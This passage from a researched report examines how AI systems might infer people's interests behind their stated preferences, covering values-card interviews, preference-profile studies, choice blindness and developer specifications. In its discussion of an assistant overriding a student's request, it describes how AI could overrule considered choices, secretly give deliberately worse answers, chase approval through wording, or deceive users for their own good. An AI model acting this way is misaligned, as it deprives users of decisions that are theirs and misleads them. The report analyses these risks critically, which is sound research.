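5. **Ranking.** If most voters agree that one value is wiser in a given context, the system draws an arrow to it from the less wise one. The values and arrows make up the moral graph.

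Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning values with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages by the links between them. Suppose forty people judge value A wiser than B, and ten judge D wiser than A. Counting votes would put A first, but PageRank puts D first because it passes A's score on to D. This assumes that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is also wiser than B.

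Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process. People whose first message sounded ideological were as likely as others to say that their values expressed what they cared about.

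The values also seemed to apply beyond the question that prompted them. When participants chose which values would be wise to apply to their question, they picked values from other people's answers to the same question 38.2% of the time and values from answers to the other two questions 38.3% of the time.

Klingefjord and colleagues also looked at 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This suggests the method can pick out relevant experience without anyone naming experts in advance, though the evidence covers only one value on one question.

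Participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. An appendix describes the 89% as the share who endorsed the wiser value over their own. Those are different judgements, since a participant could think her value was placed fairly and still prefer it to the one judged wiser.

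### A participant who objected

All these figures measure approval, so they are weaker evidence that the cards describe what participants were trying to secure or protect when they first answered. Klingefjord and colleagues published one full interview, which shows how a participant's approval of a card can differ from the card's accuracy about those original aims.

The participant first said that the girl should not have an abortion, because life is sacred to God and the baby feels pain and has a soul. GPT-4 then asked about a difficult decision of her own. She recalled once thinking she was pregnant at college, and said she would have had an abortion then because she was more concerned about herself. After more questions, GPT-4 asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she agreed.

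The resulting card was called "Religious Adherence". It told ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs, and listed feelings of loyalty and blessing among the things to attend to, though she had mentioned neither. The baby, whom she had mentioned in her first message, was not on the card.

She approved of the card for Christians, but objected that encouraging Muslims or Buddhists to follow their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 assured her that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with everyone, but she still said no. When it asked again, this time only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The interview ended there, and her value went into a graph designed to guide an AI system's answers to people in general.

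Klingefjord and colleagues present this interview as a success because it started with the most ideological reply to the abortion question and arrived at a personal value. But the simplest reading of that reply is that the participant wanted to protect the baby's life. If so, the interview replaced her interest with one that other people would find easier to accept. The winning value in that part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", emphasises the girl's own conscience and relationship with her faith, so it could support her in choosing an abortion, which the participant considered murder.

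The votes on wisdom raise a similar worry, because GPT-4 writes the stories to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. In one story, a person who relies on discipline feels exhausted and uninspired until a conversation about astronomy shows how much more curiosity can achieve. A writer could just as easily describe someone who drifts from one enthusiasm to the next until a daily routine helps her finish something. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could measure this by giving another group stories in which the values change in the opposite direction. If that group also reported gains in wisdom, the votes would reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

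The work has since grown into a broader research programme. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls for "thick models of value", with enough structure to distinguish lasting values from passing fads, addictions and social pressure, without imposing one vision of a good life. It proposes that AI systems, companies, markets and regulators all use such models. In one example, a user asks an assistant about health, and the assistant clarifies that the user cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible. The paper counts the values card's lists among these models, but describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

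### Correcting a model's account of one's preferences

Another approach is to infer a person's preferences from her choices, describe them to her in words and let her correct the description. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with moral dilemmas and films. Any two films differ in countless ways, so a single choice says little about which difference mattered. Their system represents each film as a list of 4,096 numbers, and nobody could work out how much each number matters to a viewer from twenty choices. They therefore reduce the problem:

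1. A language model reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one.
2. It groups these reasons into ten named dimensions. For films, these include emotional depth, humour and action.
3. It compares options on each dimension, and the system turns the comparisons into scores.
4. The system finds the pattern in the 4,096 numbers that best predicts each score.
5. It then fits the viewer's choices using only those ten patterns.

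After each choice, some participants also saw statements about what the choice suggested, such as that they loved emotionally rich films. One group could affirm or remove each statement. Another could change its level, from preferring to skip such films up to loving them. The system combined these corrections with the choices by finding the weights θ that minimise:

−Σ log P(choice given θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

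The first term penalises weights that make the person's choices improbable, and the second penalises large weights. The third pulls the result towards θ̄, the set of weights that her corrections suggest, and μ controls how strongly it does so.

Wojtowicz and colleagues had 450 people judge moral dilemmas and 449 choose between films, with twenty choices each. They measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the same person's other choices. They also asked people in the two correction groups to compare a summary of their preferences that used their corrections with one that did not. Positive scores in the last two columns indicate a preference for the summary that used the corrections.

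| Change to the system | Accuracy, dilemmas (percentage points) | Accuracy, films (percentage points) | Summary score, dilemmas | Summary score, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 | Not analysed | Not analysed |
| Adding "affirm or remove" corrections | +4.5 | −0.7 | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Adding corrections to the level | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

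Every accuracy gain in the table was statistically significant, but the small drop for films was not. The advantage of the corrections was largest when the system had seen few choices and shrank as it saw more.

The first row is good evidence that language models know which features tend to matter to people, since nobody in that comparison had seen or approved a description. The "affirm or remove" result for films is more worrying, because viewers clearly preferred the summary that used their corrections even though the corrections didn't improve accuracy. They may have preferred it partly because it repeated what they had just told the system. The comparison also isn't exact, because the summaries used the settings in place during the experiment, while the accuracy figures use settings that the researchers selected afterwards. Still, the result gives developers good reason not to treat a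 user's approval of a profile as proof that it is accurate.

Even the gains in accuracy have two possible explanations. A viewer who agrees that she loves emotional depth may be describing her taste accurately. Or she may take the statement as a description of the kind of viewer she is and choose later films to match. Either would make her corrections good predictors of her choices in the same session.

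The profile also leaves out the interests behind her preferences. It may record that she likes emotionally rich films, but not whether she watches them for a good cry or because her husband enjoys discussing them.

### Guessing the motive behind a request

Language models can also guess at motives directly. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, give the example of a user who isn't comfortable sharing her real-time location but wants to keep her family updated. An assistant could suggest an app that sends her location whenever she arrives somewhere. This respects her words, since the sharing isn't continuous, but the app builds a record of her movements. If she cares about privacy in general, she won't want it.

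To teach a model to notice such things, Li and colleagues built DeepPref, a dataset of 3,000 scenarios that each pair a stated preference with a question. They prompted a language model to play five experts, including a psychologist, a sociologist and a contrarian, and to suggest the motivation or need behind each preference. They also prompted it for deeper preferences that the user had not stated and might not be aware of. Another language model criticised and scored each step. Li and colleagues then used the scored reasoning to train a small model.

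A language model judged answers to 300 test scenarios. It found that the trained model identified an unstated preference in 65.0% of its answers, compared with 25.3% for the original model reasoning step by step. It also found potentially misleading suggestions in 32.3% of the trained model's answers, down from 50.3%. People who manually reviewed 300 judgements agreed with 96% of them.

None of this measures whether the motives were correct. The preferences come from constructed scenarios, so there is no user whose motive could confirm or refute a guess. The judge's instructions include a question about whether an answer found a deeper theme and a warning against baseless assumptions, but the judge and the human reviewers can assess only how plausible a guess sounds. The training scores are a further problem because they are lower for obvious motives, which are often right. Most people who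 press B in a lift, for example, want to go to the basement. Under the scoring instructions, which reward "creative, plausible, and non-obvious" leaps, a safe, logical but fairly obvious inference can score at most 0.69 out of 1, and the highest scores are for surprising insights.

In one of the dataset's examples, a user wants countryside activities that don't involve animals because of allergies in the family. The first hypothesis, that the user values the family's health and comfort, scored 0.78. A later one, that the user subconsciously prefers outings with quiet, low-stimulation social connection, scored 0.83. The user had already given a reason, and nothing in it suggests a wish for quiet conversation. The stated reason was useful by itself. Some of the answers suggested watching birds from a distance, which involves animals but is unlikely to set off allergies.

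Li and colleagues also ran a small test in which human raters scored how well several models adapted to a user over ten turns of conversation. Their model averaged 3.92 out of 5, and the best alternative averaged 3.86. That difference is too small to show that guessing at deep motives improves conversations. In a real conversation, an assistant could ask the first user whether she minds an app keeping a record of where she has been.

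### Reasons people cannot know

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices, so when asked to explain a choice, they look for a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. In one study, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the experimenters suggested it.

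This is strong evidence that people can be wrong about what caused a choice, but they may find it easier to know what they wanted. The shoppers were wrong about why they chose one pair of stockings, but there is no reason to think they were wrong about wanting the best pair. Similarly, the patient who asked for antibiotics could tell her doctor about Friday's interview even if she had no idea that an advertisement had led her to ask for them.

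Nisbett and Wilson's argument is a bigger problem when the aim itself is in doubt. A man who gives to a hospital may say he wants to help the sick, even though he would not have given if his colleagues hadn't been watching. If he explains the gift by looking for a plausible motive, he will probably settle on helping the sick because it is more flattering.

Experiments on choice blindness get people to explain choices they did not make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed the swap about three quarters of the time, and many explained their choice by describing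 the face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen was not wearing any.

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) found something similar with moral opinions, which people may care about more than which of two strangers is more attractive. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, participants filled in a questionnaire on issues such as government surveillance of email. A trick page then reversed the meaning of two statements they had rated. When participants read their answers back and discussed them, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it.

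These results should make us cautious about explanations written by a language model. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments had to make up their own reasons, while someone reading a values card or a profile of her tastes only has to approve a fluent and usually flattering account. If people can defend a moral position they rejected a few minutes earlier, many could presumably approve an inaccurate account of their motives. But the experiments relied on deception and asked for immediate answers. They show that people can fail to notice a false account of their views, not that most of what people say about themselves is false.

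### Questions that change the answer

An interview may also give people preferences they did not have before. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form preferences through interaction with their surroundings, including the AI systems they use, rather than simply revealing preferences they already hold. On this view, "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". Their paper draws on earlier research and includes no new experiment. One earlier finding is that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Another is that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences were initially weak or uncertain.

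Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals to commitments about identity and abstract values. They think all the layers can change, but they cite research showing that people often keep a goal while switching between ways of pursuing it. This gives some support to reading preferences through interests. For example, describing a treatment differently may change whether a patient wants it, but she still wants to stay alive.

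A system's description can more easily change interests that a person has barely thought about. Suppose a viewer with no settled taste reads that she loves emotional depth, begins to choose films for it and comes to enjoy them. A month later, the system's initially wrong description has become accurate. A developer who checked it only then would think the system had discovered a taste she already had. Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to ask how a system changes people's preferences over time, as well as whether it satisfies them.

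### How to tell discovery from suggestion

A basic test is to predict choices the person has not yet made. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) prompts a language model to predict someone's next choice between policies for allocating donor hearts, given her earlier choices and her explanations. Running the same test without the explanations would show how much they improve the predictions. Her explanations might still be true even if the predictions were just as good without them.

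A delay makes it harder to pass the test by repetition. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), participants played a role-playing game about privacy, and a language model used the results to infer their moral outlook. A few days later, the participants answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a café to get a 50% discount. The researchers compared these answers with the model's predictions and with those of a standard version of GPT. The second comparison matters because a model can guess many people's answers without knowing anything about them.

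Delay alone can't rule out suggestion, since people may remember and live up to what a system has told them. To test for this, researchers can write an account of each person's interests and show a random half of the people their accounts. For example, a generic profile might predict 60% of later choices, while individual accounts predict 70% among people who never saw theirs and 78% among people who did. The ten-point gain over the generic profile is discovery, because people who never saw their accounts couldn't have been following a suggestion. The other eight points come from seeing the account, which may have influenced people's choices by suggestion or may have helped them act on interests they already had.

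Researchers could help separate those two possibilities by giving some people a stranger's account and telling them it is their own. If these people approve it as readily as others approve their real accounts, approval is weak evidence that an account is accurate. If their later choices also shift towards the stranger's tastes, the account has changed what they want. The same check would work for values cards. Researchers would have to tell participants about the deception afterwards, as they do in experiments on choice blindness.

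An explanation that predicts familiar choices may still not reveal the interest behind them. A reader who always asks for the window to be shut may dislike the draught or the traffic noise, and both explanations predict that she will ask again tomorrow. But if the librarian offers to open a window in the next room, on the same noisy street, a reader who minds only the draught should be happy with that, while one who minds the noise should not. The librarian should make the offer before suggesting any reason for the request, so that the reader can't just repeat the librarian's theory.

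## Who decides when a stated preference conflicts with an inferred interest?

If the reader turns down the librarian's offer and still wants her own window shut, the librarian has to choose between shutting it and acting on a theory about what the reader really wants. An AI assistant faces the same choice whenever a person's request seems to work against their aims.

Suppose a student on a statistics course asks an assistant for finished answers to ten exercises due the next morning. Earlier in the term, she told it that she wanted to learn to analyse data. The assistant infers that she still wants to learn, and finished answers won't teach her much. The exercises are compulsory but carry no marks, and the course allows help from AI, so she would not be cheating. If they did carry marks, other students would have a claim to fair treatment, and her wishes alone would not settle the matter.

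She may believe that reading the answers will prepare her for the exam, when the exam will have new problems that she must solve on her own. Or she may know this and want the answers anyway, because she starts work at six and would rather sleep. The table shows how four responses would turn out in each case.

| Response | What the assistant does | If she is wrong about the exam | If she has chosen to sleep |
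|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Writes the answers | She finds out at the exam | She gets what she wants |
| Supply the missing fact | Tells her what the exam is like, then writes the answers if she still wants them | She can change her request | She reads one extra sentence |
| Ask | Asks whether she wants to learn the material | She may say yes and still want the answers | She has to explain herself, then gets them |
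| Override | Withholds the answers and gives hints | She probably learns more | She loses sleep or tries another assistant |

Asking the student what she wants is of limited help when she is wrong about the exam. She can truthfully say that she wants to learn, because she thinks the answers will teach her. Asking is more useful when the assistant is unsure of her goal, for instance if she had never mentioned wanting to learn.

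### A mistake or a trade-off

Douglas Bernheim, who helped develop the cautious method of purification, proposed a two-part test for calling a choice a mistake. As Thoma (2020) explains in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, the choice must rest on an understanding of the options that conflicts with information available to the person, and it must be true that she would have chosen differently without that error. The student meets the first condition if the course handbook describes the exam. Whether she meets the second depends on what she would have asked for had she read it.

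An economist assessing a pension scheme for a million people has to estimate what they would choose if they were better informed. The assistant can tell the student about the exam and see what she does. If she then asks for hints instead, her original request was a mistake by her own standards. If she still wants the answers, the assistant has no good evidence that her request was a mistake.

The student who has chosen to sleep already has the relevant facts. She wants to learn and she wants to sleep, and tonight she can't do much of both. An assistant that withheld the answers would be ranking her interest in learning above her interest in sleep. Sleep is the interest behind tonight's request, so putting learning first would be a judgement about what benefits her. That judgement can be mistaken for an interpretation of her request because learning sounds like a deeper aim than a night's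 rest.

### Why take her at her word?

One reason to give the student the answers is that she is entitled to decide how to spend her evening. Respecting a person's own view of her interests doesn't require believing that getting what she wants is what makes her life go well. Thoma notes that one can also defend such respect by appealing to the value of autonomy, or to doubts about how well anyone can know what is good for someone else. So the assistant's developers could believe that the student would be better off studying and still hold that the decision is hers.

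The assistant may also have misread her. It has only a few messages to go on and doesn't know about her job. She may have already done all ten exercises and want the answers to check her work, in which case giving her finished answers would serve the interest the assistant thinks they would harm.

Suppose 100 students make this request, of whom 60 are wrong about the exam and 40 have thought the matter through. An assistant that complies without comment fails the 60, while one that overrides everyone fails the 40. If it tells everyone about the exam and then does as they ask, it serves the 40 and also those of the 60 who take the fact in. Overriding therefore serves more students only if over 40 of the 60 would ignore or misunderstand what the assistant told them. So to justify overriding someone, an assistant needs both a good guess about her interests and reason to think that telling her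 wouldn't work. This count treats both failures as equally bad, though many people would think it worse to override a considered choice than to grant a mistaken request.

The interpreter may also have something to gain. A company that sells subscriptions might profit from concluding that the student wants long tutoring sessions, or that she wants answers, which she then comes to depend on. She would find it hard to show that the company had picked the interpretation that suited it, because her behaviour is consistent with many different goals. It is easier to check whether the company followed her request, because anyone can compare what she asked for with what she got.

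### Counting opportunities instead

Robert Sugden, one of the three economists who criticised the idea of an inner rational agent, wants economists to stop correcting people's preferences altogether. In his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he addresses his recommendations to citizens rather than to a government acting for their good. Each citizen has to be able to see that an arrangement is in her interests as she understands them. According to Thoma, Sugden proposes the Opportunity Criterion, under which a person's welfare increases whenever she keeps all her options and gains at least one more.

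Sugden's criterion ranks menus of options without ranking the options on them. For a student, it therefore favours an assistant that offers both finished answers and tutoring over one that offers only one of these. The criterion resembles Barry's definition of interests in terms of opportunities, but unlike Barry's definition, it doesn't require knowing what a person wants.

This is a good argument against removing finished answers from the menu, but the criterion can't rank an assistant that offers only answers against one that offers only tutoring, because neither menu contains the other. It also doesn't determine which option the assistant should mention first when it offers both, although the order may well affect what a tired student picks.

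Temptation causes a different problem. A student who expects to give in and look at the answers at midnight might want a way to lock them until morning. The lock gives her one more option in the afternoon, but using it leaves her fewer at midnight. Someone applying the criterion has to decide which of these moments counts.

### Thoma's answer to Sugden

Thoma thinks Sugden gives up on ranking options too soon. She accepts his case against hidden, perfectly consistent preferences, but she locates people's interests in what she calls direct desires, the attitudes they have to features of the options before they start to deliberate. People work out their preferences from these desires, so their preferences can be mistaken by their own standards. In the student's case, the direct desires would be for understanding and for sleep, and her preference for finished answers is her attempt to satisfy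 them.

On this view, an economist can say that one option serves a person better than another without appealing to anyone else's idea of a good life. If the person's desires are too vague to show which of two options is better, the economist leaves the question open.

The correction must not change the desires it starts from. Thoma notes that if she knew all publicly available information, she would no longer want to read and learn, and would always prefer to do something else. Similarly, a fully informed version of the student would already know statistics and have no use for a tutor, but we can't infer from this what the actual student wants from her course.

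Thoma concludes that economists can correct some choices while deferring to people about their ends. Her approach permits "means paternalism", which helps people achieve their own ends when they would choose the wrong means. But she closes by asking why, if we defer to people who are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, we shouldn't also defer to them when they are wrong about means.

The answer depends on why we defer. If we defer out of humility, there is a relevant difference between aims and means, since the assistant may well know more than the student about the exam but less about how much she needs to sleep. If we defer out of respect for autonomy, the difference is harder to defend, because running one's own life includes deciding how to pursue one's aims, sometimes badly. In either case, the assistant may tell her about the exam, since she still chooses the means. Thoma's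 doubt is therefore more serious for a government that bans or taxes an option than for an assistant that can talk to the person affected.

### Asking her to approve the interpretation

An assistant could try to interpret what the student wants and still defer to her by asking whether she agrees. It might say that she seems to want to be able to solve these problems herself, and offer to work through two of them with her before writing out the rest. If she agrees, it proceeds that way; otherwise it gives her the answers. This would catch many misreadings, and it might suggest an arrangement she hadn't thought of.

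But the assistant chooses how to word the question. It could ask whether the student wants to understand the material or just get it over with, or whether she wants to go to bed or spend three hours on exercises that carry no marks. Both questions are accurate, but they would probably get different answers. She might also approve a reading that doesn't fit her, since the choice-blindness experiments found that people can fail to notice when an account of their own views is false. If developers rewarded an assistant whenever users approved its interpretations, training would favour whichever wording won approval, and a high approval rate would be poor evidence that the interpretations were correct.

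Approval given later has a similar weakness. After a term of tutoring, the student may be glad that the assistant made her work, but she might also have been glad of the free evenings if it had written all her answers. If she would approve of either policy afterward, her approval can't show which one served the interests she began with.

Predicted approval is weaker still, because an interpreter who says the student *would* agree on reflection has not asked her, and the prediction may repeat any error that led to the interpretation.

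These problems make a yes less reliable than a no. If the wording pushes the student towards agreeing and she refuses anyway, her refusal is fairly good evidence that the reading is wrong, or at least that she doesn't want the assistant to act on it. If she agrees, the wording may be part of the reason. An assistant can therefore treat her refusal as final, and her agreement as permission to go ahead but not as proof that it has understood her. Refusing also has to be easy, because if she has to argue for her answers three times, she may give in just to end the conversation.

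### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their assistants to do

Two leading developers have published documents that address this conflict. Anthropic released its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI updated its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions.

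*Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, lists what Claude should attend to in a request, including the user's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and well-being. Final goals are the deeper motivations behind a request, so they are close to what this report calls interests. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), quotes and summarises the spec's new passages on the same topics.

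| Topic | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Literal requests | Read them neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. | Follow both the letter and the spirit. Purely literal obedience fails in cases the user did not foresee. |
| Underlying goals | Mention other bugs while fixing the one the user asked about, but don't assume too much about what she "really" wants. | Consider how she might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, but don't treat that prediction as her decision. |
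| Autonomy | Voice any concerns, then respect her wishes about matters within her own life. | Warn her if the choice looks bad, but let her make it. |
| Well-being | Give weight to her long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic. | Help her reflect when a harder choice may better serve her deeper commitments. |

Both developers reject literal obedience and assistants that quietly act on their own view of what someone wants. In the coursework case, both documents seem to favour telling the student about the exam and writing the answers if she still wants them.

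The constitution gives Claude somewhat more reason to encourage her to study. Askell and Carlsmith consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. They make exceptions for people who have said they want to improve their own abilities, as the student did earlier in the term, and for cases where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in the person's interest. The second exception relies on inference, so it carries the risks of predicted approval. The constitution also tells Claude to respect decisions within a user's own purview, and it has no formula for weighing that respect against her flourishing.

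Claude may decline all or part of a task, but it must be open about doing so. It may not give a worse answer while implying that this is the best it can do. So it may not override a student's stated preference by giving her deliberately vague answers so that she has to work out the details herself.

OpenAI illustrates predicted preferences with an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility and help her think it over. In the previous version, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI already sought to maximise users' autonomy and made many instructions easy to override to avoid paternalism. It also warned against misunderstanding a task, as when a user asks for help cleaning up her desktop and the assistant deletes all her files.

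Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in practice, and complains that the answers to many of the new examples are obvious for several reasons, so they give little guidance in difficult cases. The email example arguably has this fault, since nearly everyone would welcome a word of caution before sending it. A student who has already thought about the exam and wants to go to bed would be a better test.

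Human agency is one of the Spec's five core values, and OpenAI explains it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This value doesn't settle the student's case, because working through the exercises would better serve her understanding, but giving her the answers she asked for would respect her choice.

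Users also have the last word only within limits that others set. Under OpenAI's chain of command, which Mowshowitz reports is essentially unchanged, a developer's instructions outrank a user's. A university that built a tutoring service on OpenAI's model could therefore tell it to withhold finished answers. The assistant would then refuse a student's request for one because of the university's policy, whatever it thought she wanted. Both documents also describe the companies' aims. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution, and OpenAI made a similar admission about its models in the 2025 Spec.

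### Systems that would resist some preferences

Two papers from 2026 argue that AI systems should do more to resist what people ask for or reward. In the workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that developers should not train AI on aggregated human preferences. People say they value accuracy and honesty, but they tend to reward agreement when they rate answers. Kazeev and Phan want developers to make competence the objective, meaning solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Preferences would still govern style and the many reasonable trade-offs that respect those limits.

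They would judge competence by results. A clinical recommendation, for example, should be judged by clinical outcomes, not by how satisfied a rater felt. The user's own goal determines which result counts, and where the goal is in dispute, they treat the choice as a legitimate trade-off between values. This works for the student who is wrong about the exam, since she wants to pass it and the answers won't help. It doesn't settle what an assistant should do for the student who has chosen to sleep, because her two goals call for different measures of success.

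Kazeev and Phan also identify a danger in their own proposal, which they call the paternalism loophole. Overconfidence can be useful, since a patient who expects too much of a treatment may take it more reliably, and a runner who overestimates her chances may train harder. A system trained only on outcomes would therefore learn to deceive people for their own good. An assistant scored on exam results might tell the student that it can't do statistics, or exaggerate how many people fail. To prevent this, Kazeev and Phan make honesty a constraint that no improvement in outcomes can override.

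That is a strong safeguard against false statements, but it leaves room for steering. Kazeev and Phan would let an assistant choose the framing, the emphasis and the order in which it reveals information, as an honest clinician can. The questions about going to bed and getting the work over with were both honest, but the choice between them could still have decided what the student did.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. They think a system can satisfy every safety rule and still do people little good. An assistant that wrote the student's answers every week might be an example.

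Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that such a system could become paternalistic if it hid its values, pushed everyone towards the same few ideals and excused this as kindness. Their main safeguard is to let users and communities choose the goals. Some people may want an assistant that simply follows instructions, while others may want it to support their long-term development. They call it "consented guidance" when a user authorises a system to align her immediate actions with her higher-order goals, and "technocratic imposition" when someone else sets or enforces those goals for her. They also want many legitimate centres of oversight, so that no single institution decides what flourishing means.

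Consent of this kind makes it much easier to justify withholding the answers, provided the student really chose the arrangement. A company's default setting that she never noticed would not be enough. Even if she did choose it, she may not have anticipated tonight's situation. Suppose she picked a tutor in September that never gives finished answers, then took the early job in November. When she asks for the answers now, she may be giving in to the temptation she had in mind in September, or responding to something she could not have foreseen.

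The tutor could have asked her in September how she wanted to cancel the rule if she changed her mind. If she had chosen a one-night delay, the tutor could now hold her to it on her own authority, even though the exercises are due in the morning. If she had chosen the right to cancel at any time, the tutor could remind her why she made the rule, but it should then write the answers.

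## Can interests be inferred without a theory of well-being?

Suppose a woman asks a travel assistant to book her a week's fishing at a lake that is closed to anglers this summer. If she loves fishing, the assistant should look for another lake. If she mainly wants to be outdoors, she might enjoy the same lake in a canoe. If she is going for the sake of her brother, a keen angler who has just lost his wife, the assistant should ask where he would like to go. The assistant seems to need facts about the woman and about lakes to choose between these, but no opinion on whether sport, nature or family makes a life go well.

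It is less clear that developers could build a whole system this way. They have to decide which motives the system should consider, which beliefs it should correct and what it should do when two of a person's aims conflict. Developers have three main strategies for staying neutral about well-being as they make these decisions: they can treat preferences as evidence of well-being, whatever well-being turns out to be; fix the form that values take but leave their content to each person; or describe people's motives without claiming anything about what benefits them.

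### Preferences as evidence of well-being

Economists often judge a public project by what people would pay for it, on the assumption that people are better off when they get what they prefer. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), Daniel Hausman, who defended parts of preference purification, and the economist Michael McPherson rejected this assumption. They argued that well-being can't consist in getting what one prefers, because people sometimes prefer things for other people's sake, and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. But economists can still use preferences as reliable evidence of what is good for people when those people are concerned with their own good and are reasonably good judges of it. Hausman and McPherson thought this made welfare economics independent of any philosophical theory of well-being.

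Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, breaks the conditions down into three assumptions about the person choosing:

- She has true beliefs about the available options.
- She is a competent judge of what is good for her.
- Her choice is aimed at her own good.

The woman who thinks the lake is open fails the first condition. If she is going for her brother's sake, she fails the third, and her request is not evidence that a week's fishing would be good for her.

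Economists without a theory of well-being need another way to tell whether people are judging their own good competently. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as the claims that enjoyment adds to well-being and illness reduces it. Hersch raises the worry that if platitudes settle what is good for people, nobody needs to study their choices. He suggests a more charitable reading, in which platitudes can show in what kinds of situation people choose well. Economists can then trust people's choices in similar situations that no platitude covers, such as deciding whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester.

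Hersch argues that even on that reading, the account gives preferences no special standing, because platitudes also support other measures. People are usually competent to report how satisfied they are with their lives, although in one experiment finding a dime on a copying machine greatly raised the satisfaction they reported. Life satisfaction surveys and moment-to-moment records of pleasure and pain are therefore evidence of well-being in the same way that choices are.

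These measures can disagree. Hersch cites research on colonoscopies in which patients' preferences barely correlated with how long the procedure lasted (0.03), but correlated much more strongly with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes (0.67). Patients may therefore prefer a longer examination with more total pain, provided it ends gently, while someone who adds up the pain will recommend the shorter one. Deciding which measure to believe would normally require asking what well-being is, and the account was meant to make that question unnecessary.

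In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2010) gave reasons for favouring preferences over happiness, arguing that the notion of happiness is ambiguous and that there are serious objections to identifying welfare with it. But these objections don't show that reports of happiness are worse evidence of welfare than preferences. Hausman maintains that preferences can be good evidence of welfare without constituting it, and the same could be true of happiness.

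Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, raised the related objection that even if preferences are evidence of well-being, someone still has to show that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence available. Hausman (2022), in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, rejects Robert Sugden's proposal to judge policies by the opportunities they provide, and recommends using preferences cautiously as indicators of well-being. This is sensible where preferences, happiness and health all point the same way, but it doesn't help with the colonoscopy patient, for whom they diverge.

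The account is also of limited use for inferring interests, because it assumes we can already infer them. An economist has to find out whether the woman wants the trip for herself or for her brother before treating her request as evidence of what is good for her. By then the economist has already inferred her interest, and may be able to stop there.

### Fixing the structure and leaving the content open

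Edelman and colleagues, who want AI systems to use structured models of what people value, doubt that anyone can correct preferences without an outside norm. Economists have proposed filters, such as ignoring choices made under the influence of addiction or counting only preferences that would survive full information. Edelman and colleagues object that every such filter relies on an outside norm, because preferences alone do not determine what counts as full information or which influences are distorting.

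They add that even collecting preferences requires a theory of value, because an interviewer has to choose a few of the infinitely many comparisons she could ask about. To learn whether someone values integrity, she might ask about telling the truth when a lie would be kinder, or about keeping a promise under pressure. She has to understand what integrity is before she can know that these questions reveal it.

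Edelman and colleagues instead propose constraining the form of values and leaving their content open, much as a grammar constrains sentences without determining what anyone says. They describe four kinds of constraint. A system could limit what a value may be about, or require it to come from people's actual practices and moral experience. It could also require a value to be useful from many standpoints, or to be a demonstrable improvement on another value. They accept that this approach takes a stance on what values are, but think it doesn't impose a single vision of a flourishing life.

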